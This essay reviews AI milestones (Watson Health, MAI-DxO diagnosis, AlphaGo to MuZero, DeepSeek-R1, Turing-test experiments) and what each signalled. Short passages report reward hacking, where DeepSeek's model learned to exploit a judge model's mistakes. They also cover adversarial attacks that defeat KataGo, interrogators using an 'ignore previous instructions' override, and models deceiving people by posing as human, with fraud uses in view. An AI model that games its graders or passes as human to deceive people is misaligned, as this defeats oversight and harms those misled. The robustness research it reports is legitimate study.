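In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the program suggested treating a man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this was a test case, not a real patient. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

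### Why the win did not carry over

IBM trained Watson on thousands of old Jeopardy clues with their answers, written in the same style as the clues in the match. Watson for Oncology had far less training data. According to STAT, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained it on invented cases, with as few as 106 for ovarian cancer.

The quiz's writers also decided the right answers in advance. In cancer care, a doctor sees how a patient does after one treatment but never learns what another would have done. IBM used the judgment of specialists at one American hospital in place of known right answers. That probably explains part of the low score for stomach cancer in China, where doctors treat the disease differently.

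Mistakes also do more harm in a clinic. On a normal *Jeopardy!* clue, a wrong answer loses as much money as a right answer wins, so a player gains on average by answering whenever their chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose that a wrong treatment does ten times as much harm as the right one does good. If advice has probability *p* of being right, the average gain from following it is *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. A system that is right on 85% of the questions it answers can therefore be a strong quiz player but a dangerous medical adviser. When Watson was unsure, it let somebody else answer, which doctors can't always do.

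A medical program also has to fit into a hospital's workflow. Somebody has to enter the patient's details, and a busy doctor needs a reason to consult the program, whereas in the quiz the clue arrived automatically and the task ended with the answer. MD Anderson's switch to new records software would have been a problem even if every recommendation had been excellent.

The match showed that Watson could find short factual answers quickly and judge how far to trust them. That was a real achievement but a small part of what IBM was promising hospitals, and the match gave no information about the rest.

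### A later system does much better

The failure was also weak evidence about the future of medical AI, though someone who read the STAT report in 2018 might have decided that AI would be no good at medical reasoning for a long time. A product with so little data and such a difficult place to work was likely to fail either way. If it had a 95% chance of failing if medical AI was far off, and an 80% chance if it was close, the likelihood ratio was only about 1.2.

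In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. Microsoft announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the test works. The system gets two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it. A third compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the difference would hardly change the patient's treatment.

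MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. In the case of a hospital patient who had drunk hand sanitiser, OpenAI's model o3 on its own suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser first and got the diagnosis right for $795. On average, though, the panel improved costs more than accuracy, and most of the skill came from o3, a general-purpose model not built for diagnosis. In the earlier version of the study, o3 alone was right on 78.6% of cases. The standard panel raised that to 81.9% and cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735.

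EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that in the newer study, MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%, and physicians without them 22%. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

In the earlier study, the physicians could not look anything up and all the cases were unusual. The newer study fixed both weaknesses, and each change made the comparison more realistic and reduced the system's lead. On the hard cases, the system led by 61 percentage points over physicians without references and by 47 points once they had references. On the more typical cases, it led by 33 points. More realistic tests might reduce the lead again, but it could shrink a lot from 33 points and the system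 would still be ahead.

Simulated cases close some of the gaps between contest and clinic better than others, and their data are still cleaner than a hospital's. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King of Microsoft said the trouble with exam questions is that no patient ever came to see him "with a nice summary". MAI-DxO has to gather the facts for itself, which is a big improvement, but the answers it gets from the case file are in clear clinical language. If the file lacks a test result, the second model makes up a plausible one. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe the hospital records used in the benchmark as close in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, when they know much more than they did at the beginning.

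Each case also has a known diagnosis. The *New England Journal* cases include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease in someone who has none. The emergency cases come from people admitted to hospital, so they probably don't show this either. Microsoft's benchmark also gives credit only for the final diagnosis, which is only part of the work. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms.

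The simulation leaves out most of the harm a mistake can do. The benchmark counts the price of tests in dollars, but a needless biopsy also brings pain, delay and some danger. The simulation also omits the workflow and the specialists to whom a general physician would refer many of the harder cases.

An earlier study in *Science* was a little closer to clinical practice because its tasks included real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model o1 outperformed physicians on these tasks. The press release said it had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro called this too optimistic, because the model had given second opinions and had not made decisions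 in real time or managed patients. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. This would test the system on what patients actually say, but would not yet measure whether their health improves.

### What Watson got right

Watson's engineers had better evidence than the match that their system could be used more widely. In 2008 they tried its architecture on questions from TREC, a government-backed series of question-answering tests, which were simpler in form than quiz clues. It answered about 35% correctly. The engineers then spent a few weeks adding components made for TREC and retraining the ranking of answers, which raised the score to over 60%. IBM's older system and one from Carnegie Mellon University, both designed for those tests, had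 scored below 50%. This was only one experiment, on another set of factual questions, but it showed that the method could do more than play *Jeopardy!*.

The team was also right about what people would want. Very many people now use large language models to answer questions on almost any subject, and doctors can ask them for a second opinion. These models work quite differently from Watson, but MAI-DxO's procedure resembles Watson's. It keeps several possible answers, looks for evidence that would distinguish between them, and settles on one when its confidence is high enough.

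That idea is older than either system. Nori and colleagues cite a program from 1968 that diagnosed kidney disease step by step, and others that reached expert level in pathology and trauma care. These programs never spread widely, largely because experts had to supply detailed data on how each finding relates to each disease. A language model learns much of that knowledge from the text it trains on.

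## Go and the difference between a system and its method

Deep Blue's approach needed a manageable number of legal moves and a quick way to score a position, and Go offers neither. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. The first player has 361 possible moves and the second has 360, so there are about 130,000 possible positions after one move each, compared with 400 in chess, according to Thompson and colleagues. Later in the game, a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 38 in chess.

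The lack of a good way to score positions was probably the bigger obstacle. With ideal pruning, looking six plies ahead in Go means scoring about 31 million positions, a number that a machine as fast as Deep Blue could process in a fraction of a second. But its engineers would have had no good way to program it to score them. In chess, counting the pieces shows roughly who is ahead. In Go, every stone has the same value, and a group that looks safe may die in a fight 40 moves later. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) attributes Go's difficulty for computers to this evaluation problem.

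In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. Specialists were less pessimistic but still expected a long wait. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, says people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recalls that programs had been stuck for years at around the level of a strong amateur.

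A result from December 2014 was a better clue than the strength of existing programs. Maddison and colleagues reported that they had trained a neural network to predict the moves of professionals. It was right in 55% of positions, about as often as a strong human player. When it played its first choice with no search, it matched a leading program that simulated two million positions per move. In 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

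Extending a trend line would have worked less well for Go than for chess. In Thompson and colleagues' data, computing power accounts for 49% of the variation in Go programs' ratings, compared with 88% for chess. Some of the difference may be noise, but new methods probably mattered more in Go, and a trend line can't predict when someone will invent a new method.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human experts. A *value network* estimates who will win from a position, which is the evaluation function that nobody had managed to write by hand.

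DeepMind trained the value network on a huge number of positions with known results, which it got from *self-play*. A copy of the policy network played against earlier copies of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves from games it won more likely. Silver and colleagues present this combination of human examples and self-play as new.

During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that Go programmers had adopted in 2006. Minimax considers every move it can't rule out. Monte Carlo tree search samples lines of play and spends most of its time on promising ones:

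1. Follow a line of play from the current position. At each step, prefer moves that have done well so far, that the policy network rates highly, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a new position, estimate who will win. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game out to the end.
3. Use this estimate to update the average for every move along the line.
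4. Repeat many thousands of times, then play the move that the search has tried most often.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for the first step in a later program. For searches of ordinary size, it comes to about

priority of a move = average value + 1.25 × probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

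Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 60 times, with an average value of 0.55, and the policy network gave A a probability of 40%. It has tried move B only twice, with an average value of 0.60 and a probability of 5%. A's priority is about 0.63 and B's is about 0.81, so the search tries B next. If B leads to poor results, its average falls and the search returns to A. The policy network therefore influences which moves the search tries, but the search's results can outweigh the network's initial preferences.

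### The match in Seoul

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol (also spelled Lee Sae Dol) four games to one between 9 and 15 March 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it had roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, though they had to guess how many processors AlphaGo's chips were equivalent to.

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players rarely do this so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent secure a lot of territory between the stone and the edge. Several commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind said its network trained on human games had estimated the chance of a person playing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo's search selected it anyway, and the stone became useful much later in the game, which AlphaGo won.

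Move 37 was better evidence about AlphaGo's method than the final score was. AlphaGo could have won the match by imitating experts and making fewer mistakes. But to choose a good move that experts would almost never play, it had to have learned something that was not in their games. If the method could do this in Go, it might also find new things in other fields.

Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, number 78. AlphaGo then played badly for several moves.

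### Removing the human games, the single game and the rules

Over the next three years DeepMind removed much of what it had given AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves and learned only from self-play, with no human games, yet became stronger than the version that had beaten Lee.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, with almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). One network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of the result. After each game, training moved the estimate closer to the actual result and the probabilities closer to the moves that the search had favoured. Because the search usually chose better moves than the network alone, learning from those moves improved the network, which in turn improved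 the search.

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and lost none of 100 games against it. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. John McCarthy had complained that chess programmers gave up on this kind of selective search. He had also said that a Go program would have to divide the board into parts, but nobody programmed AlphaGo or AlphaZero to do that. Their networks may have learned to do something similar, but the engineers didn't need to know how.

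MuZero (2019) did without most of the rules. AlphaZero searched using a simulator that computed the board after each move. MuZero had to learn a substitute. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how a move would change those numbers, and a third uses them to predict good moves and the likely winner. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. It was still given the legal moves in the current position.

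| Program | Learned from human games | Had the rules during search | Games | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Go | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Go | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | Yes |

DeepMind never removed the score from any program in the table, and each program could play as many games as its engineers had the computing power to run and learn exactly how well it had done. The Atari results suggest that planning depends on a good model of the task. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it had up to 100 times longer to search than in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped only a little, which Schrittwieser and colleagues think may be because its learned model was less accurate there.

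### Losing to a weak player

Even within Go, a program that could beat champions could not necessarily beat everyone. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

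The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This one lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

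The adversary, which loses to amateurs, won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched deeply enough to be well above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

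KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the original adversary stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved program. One beat the version from December 2023 in 65% of games with a variation on the ring. The team tried two further defences:

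- They ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo trained against each new adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games against moderate search but only 4% against deeper search. The last adversary from the arms race still won 42% of games against very deep search.
- They built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame. It lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

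Defending against one known attack was easy, but none of the defences held against a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program trained only against copies of itself may never encounter the strange positions it misplays. If they are right, the weakness comes from the training method and not from KataGo in particular. People have beaten several other top Go programs with the same trick, which is consistent with this explanation.

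A match against a champion measures how well a program does against opponents who try to play good Go. A high average result is weak evidence of the program's worst-case strength, which is how well it does against its most difficult opponent. Elo ratings can't show the difference because they put all players in a single order of strength. Here KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single order can be right. KataGo's users had not found the weakness in about three years of public play. It hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to study the game, but it would matter a great deal in a system that fraudsters or hackers had a reason to probe.

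### From Go to algorithms and reasoning models

AlphaGo could do nothing outside Go. Even AlphaZero, which used one algorithm for three games, needed a separately trained player for each, and the one trained on chess could not play shogi. The win in Seoul was therefore no evidence that AlphaGo had broad ability. The method did work on other problems, and its clearest successes were on those with an exact score.

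In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a direct descendant of AlphaZero, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. DeepMind turned the problem into a one-player game in which each move adds one multiplication to a procedure, and the aim is to complete a correct procedure in as few moves as possible. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a procedure with 47 multiplications. The previous best, known since 1969, needed 49. In 2023 another descendant, AlphaDev, found faster routines for sorting short lists, and these routines became part of a widely used programming library. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof belongs to the same family.

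The link to *reasoning models* is looser. These are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. It published little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

DeepSeek started with a language model that had learned to predict text and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then checked whether the final answer was right or, for programming, ran the code on test cases. The training method scores each answer against the rest of its group:

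advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and four of the 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes text like the right answers more likely. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to check its own steps and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it worked solutions during this stage.

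This resembles AlphaZero, since the model learns from its own attempts and an exact reward. But the training algorithm is a simplified version of one from 2017 that did not come from the Go programs, and there is no opponent. In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so the learner always has a fair chance of winning. DeepSeek's model has to get some questions right before it can improve. If all 16 of its answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

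Inspired by AlphaGo, DeepSeek's researchers also tried using Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible chains of reasoning. They gave up on it for training because text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and because they found it hard to train a value network to judge unfinished reasoning. Other researchers have kept trying, and *DeepSearch* (2025) proposes using tree search to relieve a bottleneck in this kind of training. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof descend from the Go programs, while DeepSeek's reasoning model shares an older and more general idea with those programs.

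DeepSeek's results also show where that idea stops working well. After the model was trained on checkable questions alone, its score on a standard test of following instructions fell from 58.6% to 46.6%. No simple program can check the answer to a task such as writing. Another model can judge the answers instead, but with longer training DeepSeek's model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The company therefore relied more on human examples for such tasks.

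### An early sign or a detour

General-purpose models came from predicting text rather than playing games, and Guo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning depended on that earlier training. When they applied reinforcement learning to smaller language models, it brought no real improvement on competition mathematics. The larger model that succeeded had first learned from 14.8 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), including much mathematics and code.

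Go was a poor guide to where broad ability in AI would come from. In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, and it became stronger than the earlier versions that had used them. Someone following the Go programs closely might have concluded that the way to general intelligence was to let machines learn from scratch in simulated worlds. Language models instead gained broad ability by learning from far more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime.

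Go was a much better sign of what would happen once broadly capable models existed. It showed that, with an exact score and plenty of practice, a machine could surpass the human examples it started with in a field where experts could not write down what they knew. Reinforcement learning later brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. AI's mathematical results in 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern.

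A milestone can be good evidence of what a kind of method will do without causing the method's later successes. Researchers might have trained reasoning models this way even if AlphaGo had never existed, so it may not deserve credit for them. Reinforcement learning is much older than AlphaGo, and DeepMind had already combined it with neural networks to play Atari games in 2013. But AlphaGo showed that such learning could go beyond simple video games and surpass the best people at something they had studied for centuries.

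It was still easy to read too much into the evidence, because the rules of Go already determine a program's score. For most work, somebody has to build a test of whether an answer is good, and AlphaGo's win didn't show how hard that would be.

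## The Turing test and whether a sign comes early or late

The result of a Turing test, unlike that of a Go game, depends on a person's opinion, so people can disagree about what a pass means and even about whether one has happened. A machine first passed the standard version about 75 years after Turing proposed it. The timing assumption is that a pass would come before the developments people expected it to signal, since otherwise it could not give warning of them.

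### Turing's question and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In most modern versions, a person and a machine both try to seem human.

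Turing's criterion contains no number, but later in his paper he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, points out that the 70% belongs only to this prediction. A machine can fulfil the prediction by fooling interrogators 30% of the time, but to meet the criterion it has to fool them as often as a man posing as a woman does, which would be half the time if interrogators can't tell the man from the woman.

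Turing also predicted that the computer would have about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of 1950. Ordinary home computers had about that much memory by 2000, so he was right about the hardware, but he seems to have underestimated what the game would require. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that eventually passed, consists of 405 billion numbers. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage he predicted.

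### Contests and a bet

The Loebner Prize, an annual competition that began in 1991, gave a medal to the most humanlike program entered, so a program could win without fooling anybody. In June 2014 the organisers of a different event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations. They used a pass mark of 30%, which they had taken from Turing's forecast. The program claimed to be a 13-year-old writing in a second language. According to *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil objected that this claim excused its mistakes.

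Kurzweil rejected the result even though it would have favored his side of a bet. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no computer would pass the test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a foundation that the winner supports (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

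The bet's terms are much stricter than Goostman's. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of questioning in all. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

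The bet was still open in December 2026. Neither man had conceded, and no official session seems to have taken place, though the rules provide for a final one in 2029. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to the forecasting site Metaculus, where 525 users together gave a computer an 85% chance of passing under these rules.

### The three-party experiments

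Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with a simpler test in which the interrogator talks to one partner, either a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and judged real people to be human in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported figures of 54% and 67% from a controlled version. But interrogators who talk to only one partner can call everybody human, which the three-party version prevents by making them choose between a person and a machine.

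In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version of the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses side by side for up to five minutes and then chose the one who seemed human. Games had a median length of eight messages.

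The machines were GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple fixed rules. ELIZA was included as a check, because if interrogators could not pick out even ELIZA, a score of 50% for another machine might only mean that they were guessing. The percentages below show how often interrogators judged the machine, rather than the real person, to be human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
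|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody can tell from a person should score about 50%. GPT-4.5 did better than that in both groups, so guessing can't explain its result. LLaMa's pass is less secure because its 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games, too few to rule out that the students could tell the difference slightly more often than not.

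Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fooled interrogators more than 30% of the time overall, so they fulfilled Turing's forecast about 25 years late but did not meet his criterion. The table also shows how low the 2014 pass mark was, since ELIZA came within three points of it among the online participants.

### Why one prompt passed and the other failed

The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also explained the game and supplied recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

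Companies train chat models to give complete, polite and well-punctuated answers, and many people now recognise that style. The style matters a great deal in this test because the interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's use of language, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. The persona gave the model a reason to write short, casual messages and to seem less knowledgeable. Seeming less knowledgeable was useful because interrogators who picked a witness as human for not knowing something tended to be right. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

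The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without adding to its knowledge of mathematics or giving it a new way to reason. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, even though GPT-4o could write computer programs and answer exam questions and ELIZA could do neither. This version of the test therefore did not detect the difference in ability between a general-purpose model and a much simpler program.

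Jones and Bergen argue that the passes are still genuine. Every program needs some instructions, and a company could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain the passes, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Playing a character through an unpredictable conversation would be hard without considerable skill with language, and ELIZA could not have followed the persona prompt.

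Programs in 1966 lacked those language skills, but models had them for some time before anyone gave them the right character to play.

### Longer conversations and sharper judges

Five minutes is a short time to tell a person from a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online participants and games fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. When the language models used the same persona as before, interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17%. The conversations contained nearly three times as many messages as before, but interrogators still did no better than chance at telling either language model from a person.

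Other formats have given people a slight advantage. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real group discussions with model-written ones and picked the real one 61% of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used 1,916 human judges to test conversation and five other tasks, such as captioning images, and found that the gap between people and AI was narrowing.

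A judge might fail to tell a machine from a person because their writing is the same, or because the judge overlooks the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations using written answers to questions about short stories. More than 3,800 people saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model. On a scale where zero means guessing, people asked to pick out the AI's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5.

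Yet a simple statistical model could identify GPT-5's answers with about 93% accuracy, using differences that people missed in features such as length, typos and punctuation. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 as a judge, far better than the people. However, the answers did not come from live conversation, and a persona that makes typos would probably remove some of the clues.

AI judges do not always perform this well. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Zhao and colleagues' judges knew that exactly one answer in each pair came from a machine, which may explain some of the difference.

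Expert interrogators might also do better than ordinary ones, but the evidence on experience is mixed. In the 2023 experiment, people who knew more about language models and had played more games were more accurate. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. The most accurate interrogators in those experiments typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, and a professional could learn to do both. Jones and Bergen leave tests that use expert judges or last an hour or more to future research. The Kurzweil and Kapor bet would use both long interviews and judges chosen by a committee.

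Kapor had doubted that a machine could pass without understanding subtle human experiences and emotions. In the three-party games, questions about human experiences were among the least effective at telling the machine from the person. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and the models have learned from it.

### Deception, gullible judges and thought

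A machine has to lie to pass the test, while a human witness only has to be honest. A model that admits to being an AI fails, however capable it is. Turing saw a version of this problem, noting that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise think very differently from a person. He called the objection very strong but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did pass. He meant the test as a sufficient sign of thought, not a necessary one. Failing it is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks ability, which is the reverse of the situation with chess before Deep Blue.

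Critics have also said that interrogators are too gullible, since people readily see a mind in simple programs. ELIZA was judged human 23% of the time, which gives this criticism some support. But many interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. They were comparing each witness with their idea of a machine as well as their idea of a person. This would also explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than real people. If so, its success may not last, because interrogators will start to suspect slangy, introverted teenagers once they learn to expect that persona from an AI.

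The philosopher John Searle objected that behaviour is not thought. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, summarises his Chinese Room argument, in which someone who knows no Chinese holds a conversation in Chinese by looking up replies in a table. No real program could work from such a table, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10⁴²⁹ possible messages of 300 characters, the limit in Jones and Bergen's experiments. That doesn't refute Searle, who would say the same of a person following any set of rules, however compact. But his objection is about understanding, and it applies equally to every test of behaviour. It doesn't affect whether passing the Turing test predicts other abilities, or what happens to someone whom a machine deceives.

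The best argument for the test is that an interrogator can ask about anything. Turing wrote that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his examples include a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. An interrogator can also follow up a weak answer and ask new questions, whereas a model may have seen a benchmark's questions in training.

Jones and Bergen's interrogators made little use of this freedom, so we can learn little from their results about what a determined examiner could find. Models also now know more than any one person, so an interrogator who asks harder questions may catch the machine because it answers too well. Turing could mostly ignore this problem, but in one of his examples the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives the wrong answer, 105,621 instead of 105,721. A machine has to make mistakes like that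 one to pass, so the test can't measure any ability beyond the human level.

### What the pass announced

By the time GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, language models had been writing code and passing professional exams for about two years, so the test was a late sign of broad abilities. The delay had little to do with those abilities, since the last step was a prompt telling the model to act shy and use slang.

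Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". *RogueAI* (2026) observes that models now routinely pass his test in casual settings, but that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence. Its explanation is that fluent text used to be a rare sign of a mind and no longer is. The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a replacement, the "Turing-AGI Test", in The Batch's *New Year Special!* (2026).

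The pass is more informative about effects that depend on seeming human. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and warn of "counterfeit people" who might replace strangers, friends or romantic partners online. Bergen mentions people who want to use bots to get social security numbers, win votes or sell products. For these purposes, a slangy persona is part of the relevant ability.

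Even here, a pass is probably not an early sign. The interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, and they could compare it with a real person. The target of a fraud usually has neither advantage. A fraudster can also succeed with a bot that would fail the test badly. If it contacts 10,000 people and one in five takes it for human, there are 2,000 possible victims. Companionship may not require deception, because many people talk to companion chatbots they know are machines. The two-party results of 2023 and 2024 came earlier and were closer to the conditions of fraud and companionship.

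Some frauds require more than the experiments tested. A swindler may spend weeks gaining someone's trust before asking for money, and the victim may want a phone call or a meeting. A fifteen-minute text chat with a stranger who has nothing to lose is poor evidence of whether a model could do that.

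## Protein folding and effects on a scientific field

Biologists wanted to solve protein folding because they needed the answers, and nobody proposed it as a test of general intelligence. That makes it the best of the six milestones for testing the impact assumption, which is that the task was holding its field back.

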